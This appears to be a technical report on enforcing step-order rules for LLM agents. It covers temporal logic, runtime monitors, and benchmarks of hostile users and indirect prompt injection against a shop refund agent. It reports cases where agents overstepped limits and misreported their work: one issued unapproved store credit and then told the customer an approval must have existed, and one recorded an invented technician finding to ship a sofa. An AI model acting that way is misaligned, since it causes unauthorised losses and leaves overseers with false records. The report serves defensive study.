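# Control-Flow Guarantees for Language-Model Agents Under Hostile Input

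## How an agent chooses its next step, and who can influence the choice

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and read their results. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as to read an order or issue a refund, that ordinary software carries out. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and answer customers. In much of this work, the order of the steps matters as well as the result. For example, a bank wants to know who is calling before anyone reads out a balance. An agent's control flow is the steps it takes and their order. A control-flow guarantee is an assurance that certain sequences of steps will never occur, or that a certain step always will.

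Engineers routinely give control-flow guarantees for conventional software. Such guarantees are harder to give for agents because the model picks each step by sampling from a probability distribution that depends on all the text in its context, and an attacker may have written some of that text.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model operates on, and the model produces new tokens one after another. The output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call, software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds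 of calls, until the model produces a message and control returns to the user. When the user answers, the next prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls.

The text that the model reads at a given moment is its context. Write c_t for the context at step t, a_t for what the model emits and o_t for the result that comes back. One pass through the loop is then

a_t ~ p( · | c_t)  and  c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + o_t

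where "~" means "sampled from" and "+" means "followed by". (When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the second equation holds only between these compressions.) An attacker who cannot touch the model or the software around it has one way in, which is to get text into c_t.

Every item in a Codex prompt has a role. The roles, from highest to lowest rank, are system, developer, user and assistant, and the ranking indicates how much weight the model should give each item. The ranking shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs, but code does not enforce it. All the items end up in one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect what the model emits next.

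*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into three parts: a model, a runtime and a tool runner. The model turns text into text. The runtime picks the tool calls out of the model's output and writes the results back into the context. The tool runner executes the calls and holds any state the tools share, such as a database. Only the tool runner acts on the world, so there is a gap between the model proposing a step and the step taking effect.

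### Fixed code, workflows and free agents

In an ordinary program, the programmer writes the branches. A refund program might check the customer's identity, load the order if the check succeeds, and pay if the order is recent enough. The customer's input determines which branch runs, but unless the program has a bug, no input can create a new path that skips the checks and goes straight to the payment. Anyone with the code can trace these paths, but an agent has no such code to read. If a refund tool is available, the model can call it as its very first step, with a probability that no programmer specified.

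Many real systems lie between the two. *Building effective agents* (Anthropic, December 2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. The patterns it describes can be ranked by how much of the control flow a piece of text can influence.

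Prompt chaining, a fixed series of model calls with optional checks in code between them, is near the rigid end. Bad text can spoil the content of a step but cannot change the order of the steps. With routing, a model sorts each request into a category, and code then runs the process for that category. Bad text can send a request down the wrong branch but cannot rearrange a fixed branch. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model creates the subtasks and hands them to other models, so the sequence itself depends on what the model has read. The same is true of a free agent, which is at the far end.

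Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict the number of steps. They say autonomy makes agents ideal for "trusted environments", but they also name customer support, including refunds, as one of two particularly promising uses. A help desk open to the public is hardly a trusted environment, so it is hard to follow both pieces of advice unless something other than the model enforces the order of the steps.

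### A shop assistant with three rules

Take an agent that answers the customers of an online shop. It has four tools. `verify_user` checks a customer's identity against the shop's records, `search_policy` retrieves passages from the shop's written policy, `get_order` reads an order, and `refund` pays money back. The shop sets three rules:

1. Verify the user before calling `get_order` or `refund`.
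2. Search the policy before stating refund terms.
3. Finish within 20 steps, counting each tool call and each reply as one step.

These are flow rules, which set the order of steps, require a particular step, or constrain the length of the run. They simplify conditions that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set for a simulated retail agent. The agent had to authenticate every customer at the start, even one who had already supplied a user ID. It could not make up information or take more than 30 actions.

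To find out whether an agent kept a flow rule, one has to look at the trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls, results and replies in one run. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked. A correct trace could look like this:

| Step | What the agent emits | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_user` with email and postcode | match, customer 318 |
| 2 | `get_order` for order 7402 | kettle, $45, delivered 6 days ago to customer 318 |
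| 3 | `search_policy` for damaged goods | refund within 30 days, to the original card |
| 4 | reply that states these terms | customer confirms |
| 5 | `refund` of $45 to the original card | paid |
| 6 | closing reply | run ends |

And here is one violation of each rule:

- Rule 1: `get_order` → `verify_user` → `search_policy` → reply with terms → `refund` → closing reply. The customer mentioned an order number and the agent looked it up at once. The violation is complete at step 1, and verifying the customer afterwards does not undo it.
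- Rule 2: `verify_user` → `get_order` → reply with terms → `refund` → closing reply. The agent told the customer about a 30-day limit without having looked it up. The limit happens to be correct, which makes no difference to the rule.
- Rule 3: `verify_user` → `search_policy` → `get_order` → `search_policy` → `get_order`, and so on past step 20 with no closing reply.

Tool names alone are not enough to judge a trace. A `verify_user` call should not count towards Rule 1 if it found no match or verified someone other than the owner of the order. Kamath and colleagues therefore record each call's inputs and outputs in the trace, along with the state of the tools at that point. Rule 2 is even harder to check, because a person or a program has to recognise that a free-text reply states refund terms.

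The loop does not rule out the bad traces. At each step this agent can call one of four tools or reply, so there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of 20 steps, even ignoring the contents of the calls. The model makes most of these sequences very unlikely but not impossible.

### The test environment τ-bench

The violations of Rules 1 and 2 above leave the shop's database in the same state as the correct trace does, with one refund of $45. This affects how to interpret experiments on such agents, many of which use τ-bench or a descendant of it. In the retail version by Yao and colleagues, a language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The agent has a written policy in its prompt and 15 tools, seven of which can change a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by rejecting a payment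 method that is not in the customer's profile, and leave the rest to the model. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the replies contain the required information. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated customer tools as well. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) added a bank in which the agent must search for the policy, the closest match to the shop's `search_policy`. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its March 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*, that the collection to be searched contains 698 documents.

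Scores have risen a long way since the original paper, in which the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks. In March 2026, Sierra reported about 85% for text agents with reasoning. The banking tasks were much harder, and GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, completed about 25% of them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, publishes ongoing measurements on its *τ²-Bench* page, where the top airline score was 80% on 20 November 2026. Older airline scores deserve some suspicion because Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original tasks.

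None of these percentages measures how often an agent follows a flow rule. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still receive full marks. Having a second language model read the transcript may not fix this. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded every database write over 2,160 airline and retail runs. Among the runs without added checks on the agent, 11.1% included a forbidden write. Im compared evaluators on 11 runs with such writes. A language-model judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy document, and a stronger judge passed 6. A minimal rule, which compared whether a write should have happened with whether the trace contained one, caught all 11. This small sample favours checking the trace with ordinary software wherever the rule is simple enough.

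### Hostile users and hostile data

The shop example has not yet included an attacker. An attacker can reach the agent's context by two routes, which differ in what the attacker controls.

A hostile user makes requests to the agent directly. They control everything in their own messages, including the story, the claimed identity and the order number, and they choose what to try after a refusal. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker only this control. Its simulated attacker talks to a retail agent, adapts to its replies and persists when it refuses, but cannot see the policy, the tool definitions or the tool calls. In the benchmark, the tools and the database behind them are trustworthy. Other researchers have assumed a better-informed attacker, whose planning software analyses the policy beforehand. A real shop should probably assume the same, because refund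 terms are usually on the shop's website.

Hostile data is attacker-written text that reaches the agent through documents, web pages, tool results or memory. The attacker need not take part in the conversation, and the user may be honest and may well be the victim. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a protected command line for agents, sets out the usual assumptions. The attacker knows the agent's system message, tool descriptions and model but cannot change them, and cannot read or alter what passes between the agent and the model. The attacker can tamper with some of the data that tools return, such as product reviews or messages in an inbox, and can see some effects of the agent's actions, for instance when the agent contacts a web server that the attacker runs.

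In the shop, where hostile data can enter depends on what each tool returns and who can write it. If `verify_user` returns only a match or a failure, its result can't carry text that someone has written. `get_order` is harmless in this respect as long as it returns only dates and amounts, but less so if it includes a delivery note that a customer typed. The results of `search_policy` are as trustworthy as the people who can edit the documents it searches.

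Both accounts of the attacker assume that the tool definitions and the software that runs the loop are sound. Some researchers instead study poisoned tool descriptions or compromised servers. In those settings, a guarantee such as "no refund without a successful verification" can fail because the attacker forges the verification. Trusting the model means assuming only that the attacker has not replaced it, and leaves open how it behaves after reading hostile text. Kim and colleagues even tested their system against attackers who dictate the model's entire output after an injection.

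The timing differs as well, and much of the choice of defence depends on it. A hostile user's text is in the context before the agent takes its first step. Hostile data usually enters with a tool result, so it cannot affect earlier steps unless it was already in the agent's memory from a previous run. A designer can use this delay by having the agent decide its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads anything else. This does not help against a hostile user, because the attacker wrote the request. Checking the user with `verify_user` does not solve the problem either, because a dishonest customer can have a genuine account. A monitor, which is software outside the model that checks each proposed step and can block it, does not depend on the delay. It can apply Rule 1 in the same way regardless of who wrote the text that led to the step.

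## Rules about order, required steps and ending, and what it means to guarantee them

Before a monitor can apply Rule 1, someone has to write the rule in a form that software can check. Flow rules in this form make up a specification. Whoever writes it must settle questions that the English wording leaves open, such as whether the agent has to verify a customer who only asks about opening hours. The form of a rule also matters because monitors can enforce only some kinds of rule.

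### Three kinds of flow rule

We number the steps of a trace from 1 to n, counting a tool call and its result as one step. A and B are statements that can be true of a step, such as "this is a refund call".

- An order rule forbids B unless A has come first. For every step at which B is true, there must be an earlier step at which A is true.
- A required-step rule demands that A is true at some step of the completed run. It can be conditional, for example that a closing reply comes after every refund.
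- An ending rule demands that the run stops, either at some point or within a fixed number of steps.

An agent that skips both steps still complies with an order rule. For example, an agent that only tells a customer the opening hours keeps Rule 1 without verifying the customer, because it never opens an order.

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out a version for traces that end. Its formulas combine simple statements about a step with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and a few operators that refer to other steps:

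- X φ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true at this step or a later one.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true at this step and every later one.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true at this step or a later one, and φ is true at every step before that.
- Last: this is the final step. It is short for ¬X true, "there is no next step".

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. The shop needs six simple statements, each true of the calls or replies in parentheses: `verified` (a `verify_user` call that finds a match), `refund` (a `refund` call), `access` (any `get_order` or `refund` call), `search` (a `search_policy` call), `terms` (a reply that states refund terms), and `close` (a closing reply).

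| Requirement | Kind | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: verify before access | order | (¬access U verified) ∨ G ¬access |
| Rule 2: search before stating terms | order | (¬terms U search) ∨ G ¬terms |
| Search the policy in every run | required step | F search |
| A closing reply after every refund | required step | G (refund → F close) |
| Rule 3: at most 20 steps | ending | ¬X²⁰ true |
| The last step is a closing reply | ending | F (close ∧ Last) |

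The formula for Rule 1 needs its second half because "until" requires its right-hand side to come true at some point. On its own, ¬access U verified would count the conversation about opening hours as a violation, since verified never becomes true in it. In the formula for Rule 3, X²⁰ stands for twenty X's in a row, and X²⁰ true means that there is a 21st step. This notation is awkward in practice. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) instead keeps a running count of calls and compares it with a bound, which here would be 20.

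Software can translate any formula of this logic into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace one step at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Rule 1 needs two working states, "waiting" and "cleared". While the automaton is waiting, a successful `verify_user` call moves it to cleared, an access has no permitted transition, and any other step leaves it waiting. Once it is cleared, Rule 1 allows everything. A monitor for this rule only has to store which of the two states the automaton is in, however long the conversation gets.

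### Safety and liveness

These formulas are true or false of complete traces, but a monitor must decide during the run. After three steps without a search, F search is false of the trace so far, but the fourth step may make it true. The policy automata in *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, therefore separate "permitted so far" from "finished". They allow every permitted beginning of a run, even if the run could not properly end there.

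Some rules can fail for good partway through a run and others cannot. This is the distinction between safety and liveness, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness a formal definition. They treat a property as a set of executions, each an infinite sequence (for a run that stops, the final state repeats forever). Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i steps, α for any finite beginning and β for any continuation. Then

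P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates P has a finite prefix σᵢ such that σᵢβ violates P for every continuation β.

P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

Rule 1 is a safety property because a premature `get_order` call breaks it, and no later verification can undo that. "The agent searches the policy at some point" is a liveness property because an agent that has not yet searched could still do so at the next step. "The run ends" and "the customer gets the refund" are also liveness properties, and correspond to two of Alpern and Schneider's examples, termination and guaranteed service.

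Many requirements are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties. The formula ¬access U verified combines a safety property (no access before verification) with a liveness property (verification happens eventually). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every execution whose finite beginnings can all be extended to executions in P. The liveness part contains every execution that is in P or outside the safety part. It is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be extended to an execution in it. Either the beginning can still be extended to an execution in P, or it has already violated the safety part, so every continuation is in the liveness part. Developers can therefore split any requirement on single executions into a part that a monitor might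 enforce and a part that they have to achieve by other means.

De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "liveness" is not quite the right word for traces that end, since after the last step it is easy to check whether a required step, such as a search, took place. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use this fact in *AgentLTL*, a rule language for agents. Their software checks the rules it can before each tool call and checks the "eventually" rules after the run is over. That is good enough for an audit, but too late to keep the customer from reading a reply that breaks one of those rules.

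### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor observes a single run, so its verdict can depend only on that run. It cannot let the run continue after an unacceptable trace on the chance that a later step will correct it, because it cannot observe future steps and the run might stop at any moment. Whenever it rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

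In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a monitor can make sure that a seller who has taken a customer's money does nothing except provide the service, but it cannot make sure that the customer gets the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. It can limit waiting time in execution steps but not in seconds, because halting the program does not stop the clock. It can therefore enforce Rule 3, which counts steps, but not "answer every customer within a minute". The result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with it. A rule against sending messages after reading a file covers only the ways of sending a message that its definition lists. If the shop later adds a tool that exports orders to a spreadsheet and nobody adds it to the definition of `access`,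 the agent can use it to hand out order details without violating Rule 1 as written.

Whether a run satisfies a flow rule depends on that run alone, so flow rules cannot express some security goals. For example, a shop might want the text in a delivery note to have no influence on whether the agent pays a refund. Checking this would require comparing the run with others in which the note was different. Schneider makes this argument about information flow in general, and notes that monitors said to prevent it actually enforce a stricter rule. In the shop's case, that could be a ban on refunds after the agent has read any delivery note.

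Halting more runs than necessary never breaks a safety property in Schneider's sense, even if the monitor stops every agent before its first step. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) therefore require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if the steps it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent if it doesn't change runs that already obey the rule.

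They also studied "edit automata", monitors that can halt a program, suppress a step it attempts, or insert one it did not attempt. Such a monitor can hold back a series of doubtful steps while the program continues as if they had gone through, then release them all if the series turns out to be acceptable. It can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. The monitor holds back every action until the record appears, so no unaudited action takes effect. This technique cannot enforce termination. Every finite beginning of an endless run is acceptable under the rule "the run ends", so the monitor lets every step through.

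How much of this applies to agents depends on whether the monitor can pretend that a tool call went through. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example where it cannot, because a program that waits for a reply will wait forever if the monitor has withheld the message. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers agents whose calls take effect at once and cannot be undone. Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor has to allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it, before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. Ray proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and only those that their memory can track, even if they can replace one call with another. The shop's easier option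 is to build a refund tool that also sends the confirmation in the same call.

### Skipped searches and endless runs as safety properties

"Search the policy at some point" is a liveness property, which a monitor that only blocks steps cannot enforce. Rule 2 is an order rule that provides most of the same benefit. It treats the reply as a step and forbids a reply with refund terms until a search has taken place. Any trace that breaks this rule contains a specific bad step, which a monitor can block.

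This works only if replies pass through the monitor before the customer sees them, so the shop's website can't display text word by word as the model produces it. The system also has to recognise refund terms in free text. The shop could avoid that by requiring a search before any free-text reply and using fixed messages for routine requests such as "please enter your email address". This stricter rule would cause unnecessary searches, but the monitor could check it without interpreting the text.

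Endless runs are simpler to prevent. "The run ends" is a liveness property, and "the run has at most 20 steps" is a safety property that implies it. A monitor that can insert steps can also ensure the customer gets a reply, by using step 20 to send a fixed message that transfers the conversation to a person.

A monitor cannot enforce the remaining requirement, that the task gets done, however it is worded. "The agent pays every valid refund within 20 steps" resembles a safety property because 20 steps without a payment are a definite failure, but a monitor can only halt the run at the limit, which leaves the refund unpaid. Whether the task gets done depends on the model, or on software that can do the task without it.

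### Three hard cases

A successful check on customer 318 should not open an order that belongs to customer 502, but the formula for Rule 1 allows it, because `verified` does not specify who. For a retail agent in τ-bench, Kamath and colleagues attach three conditions to the earlier check: it succeeded, the user it returned owns the order, and the order exists. In temporal logic there is then one formula for each order o:

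(¬access(o) U verified(owner(o))) ∨ G ¬access(o)

This is still a safety property, but the monitor needs more memory to store which customers have passed the check. It also has to look up the order's owner in the shop's database itself, because the agent isn't yet allowed to open the order. It should take the customer's identity from the result of the check, not from anything the model writes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that got past authentication checks with made-up user identifiers. A caller who knows another customer's email and postcode will still pass, and no rule about the order of steps can prevent that.

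In the next case, the agent keeps Rule 2 by searching the policy, but it receives a passage about a 30-day limit and tells the customer that the limit is 60 days. A further rule could follow an example from Elkoussy and Perez. Two runs of an agent that answers questions about code end in the same correct answer, but in one of them the agent never looked at the code. They check that a search comes before the answer, that the agent opened a file, and that every identifier, file path and number in the answer appears in some tool result. The last check, which they call grounding, would catch the 60 days as long as no tool result contained that number. If the reply is a step that the monitor can block, grounding is a safety property too.

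Grounding does not show that the agent used what it found. The number 30 might come from a passage about deliveries, or the model might have produced it from memory and happened to match. Strictly, "the agent used the result" means that a different result would have led to a different reply. Checking this requires comparing runs, as with the question about the delivery note, so no check on a single trace can establish it.

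A customer may want to know which of her 30 orders qualify for a refund. An agent that opens them one at a time would finish, but Rule 3 stops it at step 20. Nobody can tell for certain from the first 20 steps whether a run is slow or endless, so any limit will either stop some useful runs or let some useless ones go on for a while. A sensible compromise is to set the limit by the size of the task. Elkoussy and Perez use test tasks with five levels of difficulty and allow 10d + 10 tool calls at level d, which is 20 for the easiest and 60 for the hardest. The shop could base its limit on the number of orders in the customer's account, provided that software, not the model, sets the limit.

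Software can also measure progress directly. Alpern and Schneider mention that proofs of liveness rest on "well-foundedness", meaning roughly that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever. If software keeps a fixed list of the orders still to be checked, the rule "the list gets shorter at least once every five steps" is a safety property, and any run that obeys it either ends or empties the list. This works for 30 orders but not for an open-ended question, which has no list to start from. A rule against repeating a call with the same inputs is easier to apply, but it doesn't stop an agent from following an endless supply of new pages.

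### Why control-flow integrity does not carry over directly

Conventional software has had a guarantee about its control flow for two decades. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) presents a defence against attackers who exploit a bug to make a program jump to code that it should not run at that point. The defence analyses the program to derive a graph of all the legitimate jumps, then rewrites the machine code to label the legitimate destinations. The program checks the label before any jump whose destination it computes while running. For example, a sorting routine that accepts different comparison functions can jump only to those functions. Even an attacker who can change everything in the program's data memory cannot make it execute an instruction outside the graph.

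An agent's code does not provide a useful graph of this kind. The software that runs the loop lets the model request any tool after any other, so a graph derived from it would permit every sequence of tool calls. When the shop's agent opens an order for an unverified customer, the loop has worked as its programmers intended, and control-flow integrity in the original sense has not been violated. The rules about which sequences are legitimate must therefore come from a source other than the loop's code.

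A person can write the policy, as the shop did with its three rules, or it can be derived from the user's request. The graph in Abadi and colleagues' work can also come from an explicit policy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It defines an agent as having control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan is a program with branches. Hostile data can affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one.

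Like any plan made from the request, this protects an honest user from hostile data but offers little protection against a hostile user. Written rules apply in both cases, but they are much looser than a plan or a program's own graph, and leave the agent free to do anything they don't cover. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that even the original version does not stop attacks that stay within the permitted graph, such as one that uses a badly checked argument to launch a dangerous program.

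### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People who claim that an agent is guaranteed to follow a rule may mean any of three things:

- Enforcement: no run that the system permits breaks the rule, whatever the model produces.
- A probability bound: the chance that a run breaks the rule is at most some number ε.
- A test result: in n trial runs, the agent broke the rule k times, and k was small or zero.

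Abadi and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean enforcement. Enforcement covers every possible output of the model, so it doesn't matter how an attacker influences the probabilities, but it does depend on the software. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, lists the conditions for a design in which a gate checks each call before it takes effect: the policy must be right, the components that validate inputs must work, every call must go through the gate, and the records of where information came from must be complete. Such conditions are fairly easy to meet for Rule 1, because it refers only to tool calls and database entries. They are harder to meet for Rule 2. If a language model decides whether a reply contains refund terms, it will miss some, so the shop can enforce only the rule "no reply that the classifier recognises as stating terms before a search".

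A runtime monitor can guarantee a safety property over a trace of any length if the trace is acceptable at the start and the monitor stores the information it needs to allow only steps that keep it acceptable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* therefore understates these guarantees when it describes them as "one-step or short-horizon". The description is fair in that such a monitor does not plan ahead, so it may let the agent reach a state from which no permitted step leads to a finished task.

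A probability bound needs a model of how the agent behaves. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), the safety property is that the system never reaches a state that a domain expert has labelled unsafe. *ProbGuard* estimates the probability that this property will hold from the current state onwards, and intervenes when that probability drops too low. The estimates come from counts in recorded runs. For a household robot in the kitchen with the stove off, 31 of 184 recorded transitions led to the stove being on, which gives 16.85%. These estimates apply to situations like those in the recordings, and an attacker will look for different ones. Even if the bound is correct, with ε = 0.1% and 10,000 conversations a day, the shop could still see ten violations daily.

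Test results are the weakest of the three and the easiest to mistake for something stronger. Santos-Grueiro ran a coding agent through 400 trial tasks and observed no unauthorised action getting past the gate. The agent completed 231 of the tasks safely. The paper rightly separates the test result from the argument about how the gate works, because even with a true failure rate of 0.75%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 400 independent runs. The number of completed tasks should be reported alongside the absence of failures, since a gate that blocked everything would also have had none.

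## Actions taken before permission checks

Rule 1 requires verification before any access to an order. The easiest way for the shop to apply it is to write it into the agent's prompt, and the model will follow it most of the time. But if the rule appears only in the prompt, nothing outside the model prevents a call that accesses an order before verification.

### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind

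An order opens only if the model proposes the call and the tool runner executes it. For a caller who has not passed the check, the probability that this happens at step t is

P(order opened) = p(`get_order` | c_t) × g_t

where g_t is 1 if the software executes the call and 0 if it blocks it. The prompt is part of the context c_t, so a rule in the prompt can only lower p, and an attacker's text in the same context can raise it again. If no software checks the rule, g_t is always 1. A check inside the `get_order` tool, or in a monitor in front of it, keeps g_t at 0 until a verification has succeeded, and until then the value of p doesn't matter.

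*SOPBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that have to follow standard operating procedures, compares two arrangements with the same tools and database. In one, the rules are in the prompt and every call goes through, while in the other, code checks the rules before each call. The benchmark records a violation whenever the agent makes a call that the code would have refused.

Other test environments leave out the code checks on purpose. The tools in *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, must not enforce any permission checks, so that the results measure only the agent's decisions. TACT-Bench, the retail test by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, has a tool that sends password-reset links. The tool's description, which the model reads, requires a verified address already on the account, but the code checks only that the account exists and then sends the link to whatever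 address the model supplies. The researchers consider this realistic because company systems often expose powerful operations and rely on the caller to have done the checks.

A model may also assume that a check exists when it doesn't. In one TACT-Bench run, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly told a customer that it could issue store credit only against an approval already on the account, and refused twice. It then called the store-credit tool anyway, reasoning that the system should reject the call if there was no approval. The tool had no such check and issued $129.99 in credit. The model then told the customer that the approval must have existed.

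### Hostile users in TACT-Bench

TACT-Bench, published in November 2026, is the main evidence on what hostile users can achieve against recent models. It has 2,852 retail tasks: 2,024 attacks and 828 honest requests. The agent has 33 tools and a written policy that explicitly forbids what each attacker wants. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the attacker and does not see the policy.

The tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote 40 by hand, 17 of them attacks, and generated the rest by changing names and order numbers, varying the tone and the number of turns, or joining two tasks together. The main results come from nine versions of each of the 17 attacks, or 153 attacks per model. The researchers then ran 353 conversations per model in which the same customer first completes an unrelated honest task. They excluded a few runs from both sets, mostly because the model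 assigned to play the attacker refused.

The table gives results as percentages of attacks. The first four columns are for attacks on their own. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | All failures | Forbidden tool call | Other unauthorised change | Legitimate outcome missed | All failures after an honest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4 | 22.9 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 63.7 |
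| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1 | 20.9 | 2.6 | 23.5 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 20.1 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 42.2 |
| Mean | 39.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 56.3 |

A run counts toward the headline failure rate if the agent calls a tool forbidden for that task or if the database does not end up in the one correct state, so the rate does not measure order violations. In 8 of the 17 attacks, the attacker gives up on the forbidden action and then requests a legitimate one, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account, and the correct state includes that legitimate action. An agent that refused everything would therefore fail about 47% of the time, close to the overall score of Mistral Large 3, without making any forbidden calls.

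Hashemi Rad and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that an agent for customers has to be safe and useful in the same conversation. This is a reasonable argument, because the agents completed 93% of the matching honest requests when nobody was attacking, so the attack seems to have caused most of the missed outcomes. But the forbidden calls are more relevant to control flow, and they make up well under half of the failures.

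A call can be forbidden without being premature. Some of the 17 attacks target an action that no earlier step could have made legitimate, such as a return after the deadline, and others target a permitted action with the wrong details, such as a receipt sent to a stranger's address. A minority concern the order of steps, as this report defines it. For example, the agent may replace a missing item only after an investigation, and may replace damaged furniture without collecting the original only after a technician has declared it a total loss. Across the six models, 22% of the missing-item attacks and 61% of the furniture attacks ended in some kind of failure.

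In one of the furniture runs, Mistral Large 3 shipped a replacement for a $1,899 sofa before any inspection. It entered a technician's total-loss finding as the reason, although no technician had visited, so the shop's records showed the inspection as complete. A monitor that accepted the agent's stated reason as evidence of an inspection would have allowed this call.

### How much the attack and the earlier task matter

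To test how much the results depend on the style of attack, Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran four other attack methods on the same tasks. Three came from earlier research, and in the fourth the attacking model had the goal and the facts but no particular method. The average failure rate across the four was 21.7%, which is 17.53 percentage points lower than with TACT-Bench's own attacks. Because there were only 17 distinct attacks, the 95% interval for this difference is wide, from 5.4 to 31.2 points. The interval for the difference between TACT-Bench's attacks and the best of the four methods just includes zero.

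Placing an unrelated honest task first raised the failure rate by a further 17.01 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 29.8. The first task gave the customer no permission relevant to the second. Longer conversations alone don't seem to explain the rise, since spreading an attack over more turns without the honest task did not increase the failure rate overall in the two models tested this way. If all 17 attacks count equally, four of them account for about three quarters of the rise. The published results separate forbidden calls from missed outcomes only for the attacks on their own, so it is unclear how much of the rise consists of forbidden actions.

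In one control experiment, the researchers sent the agent the complete policy again just before the attack began. Across two models, the failure rate was 50.4% without this reminder and 51.3% with it. The effect of the honest first task is therefore probably not caused by the policy being too far back in the conversation.

A code check on the same tools had more effect, reducing the share of attacks that led to a forbidden call from 16.1% to 7.5%. The check used the proposed call, the database and the results of earlier tool calls, but it had no access to the conversation, which some of the shop's rules depend on.

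*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from a broader test, with 22 types of attack in seven domains. It counts a run as unsafe only if the agent performs or enables something the policy prohibits. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 2% of runs, compared with 12.4% for forbidden calls and 36.0% for all failures in TACT-Bench. Mistral Large 3 did much worse in *BLINDSPOT*, at 58%, so the difference is not simply that one test is easier. Failure rates from either benchmark are hard to interpret without knowing how it defines failure and which tasks it includes. Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary.

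Some *BLINDSPOT* attacks rely on approvals that were valid earlier in the conversation but have expired by the time the agent acts. The shop's formula for Rule 1 would miss such failures because, under it, a caller who passes the check once stays verified for the rest of the run. If the shop wants verification to expire after, say, ten steps, the specification has to include that limit.

Unsafe actions also tended to come late in conversations. GPT-4o, an older model, failed in 5% of runs when Asif and colleagues limited attackers to a single turn and in 22% over full conversations. Attackers who could react to the agent's replies did better against all 13 models than those who could not. For Claude Opus 4.6, the failure rate rose from 1% to 4%. Testing an agent with short, fixed scripts will probably underestimate its failure rate.

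### A direct test of "authenticate first"

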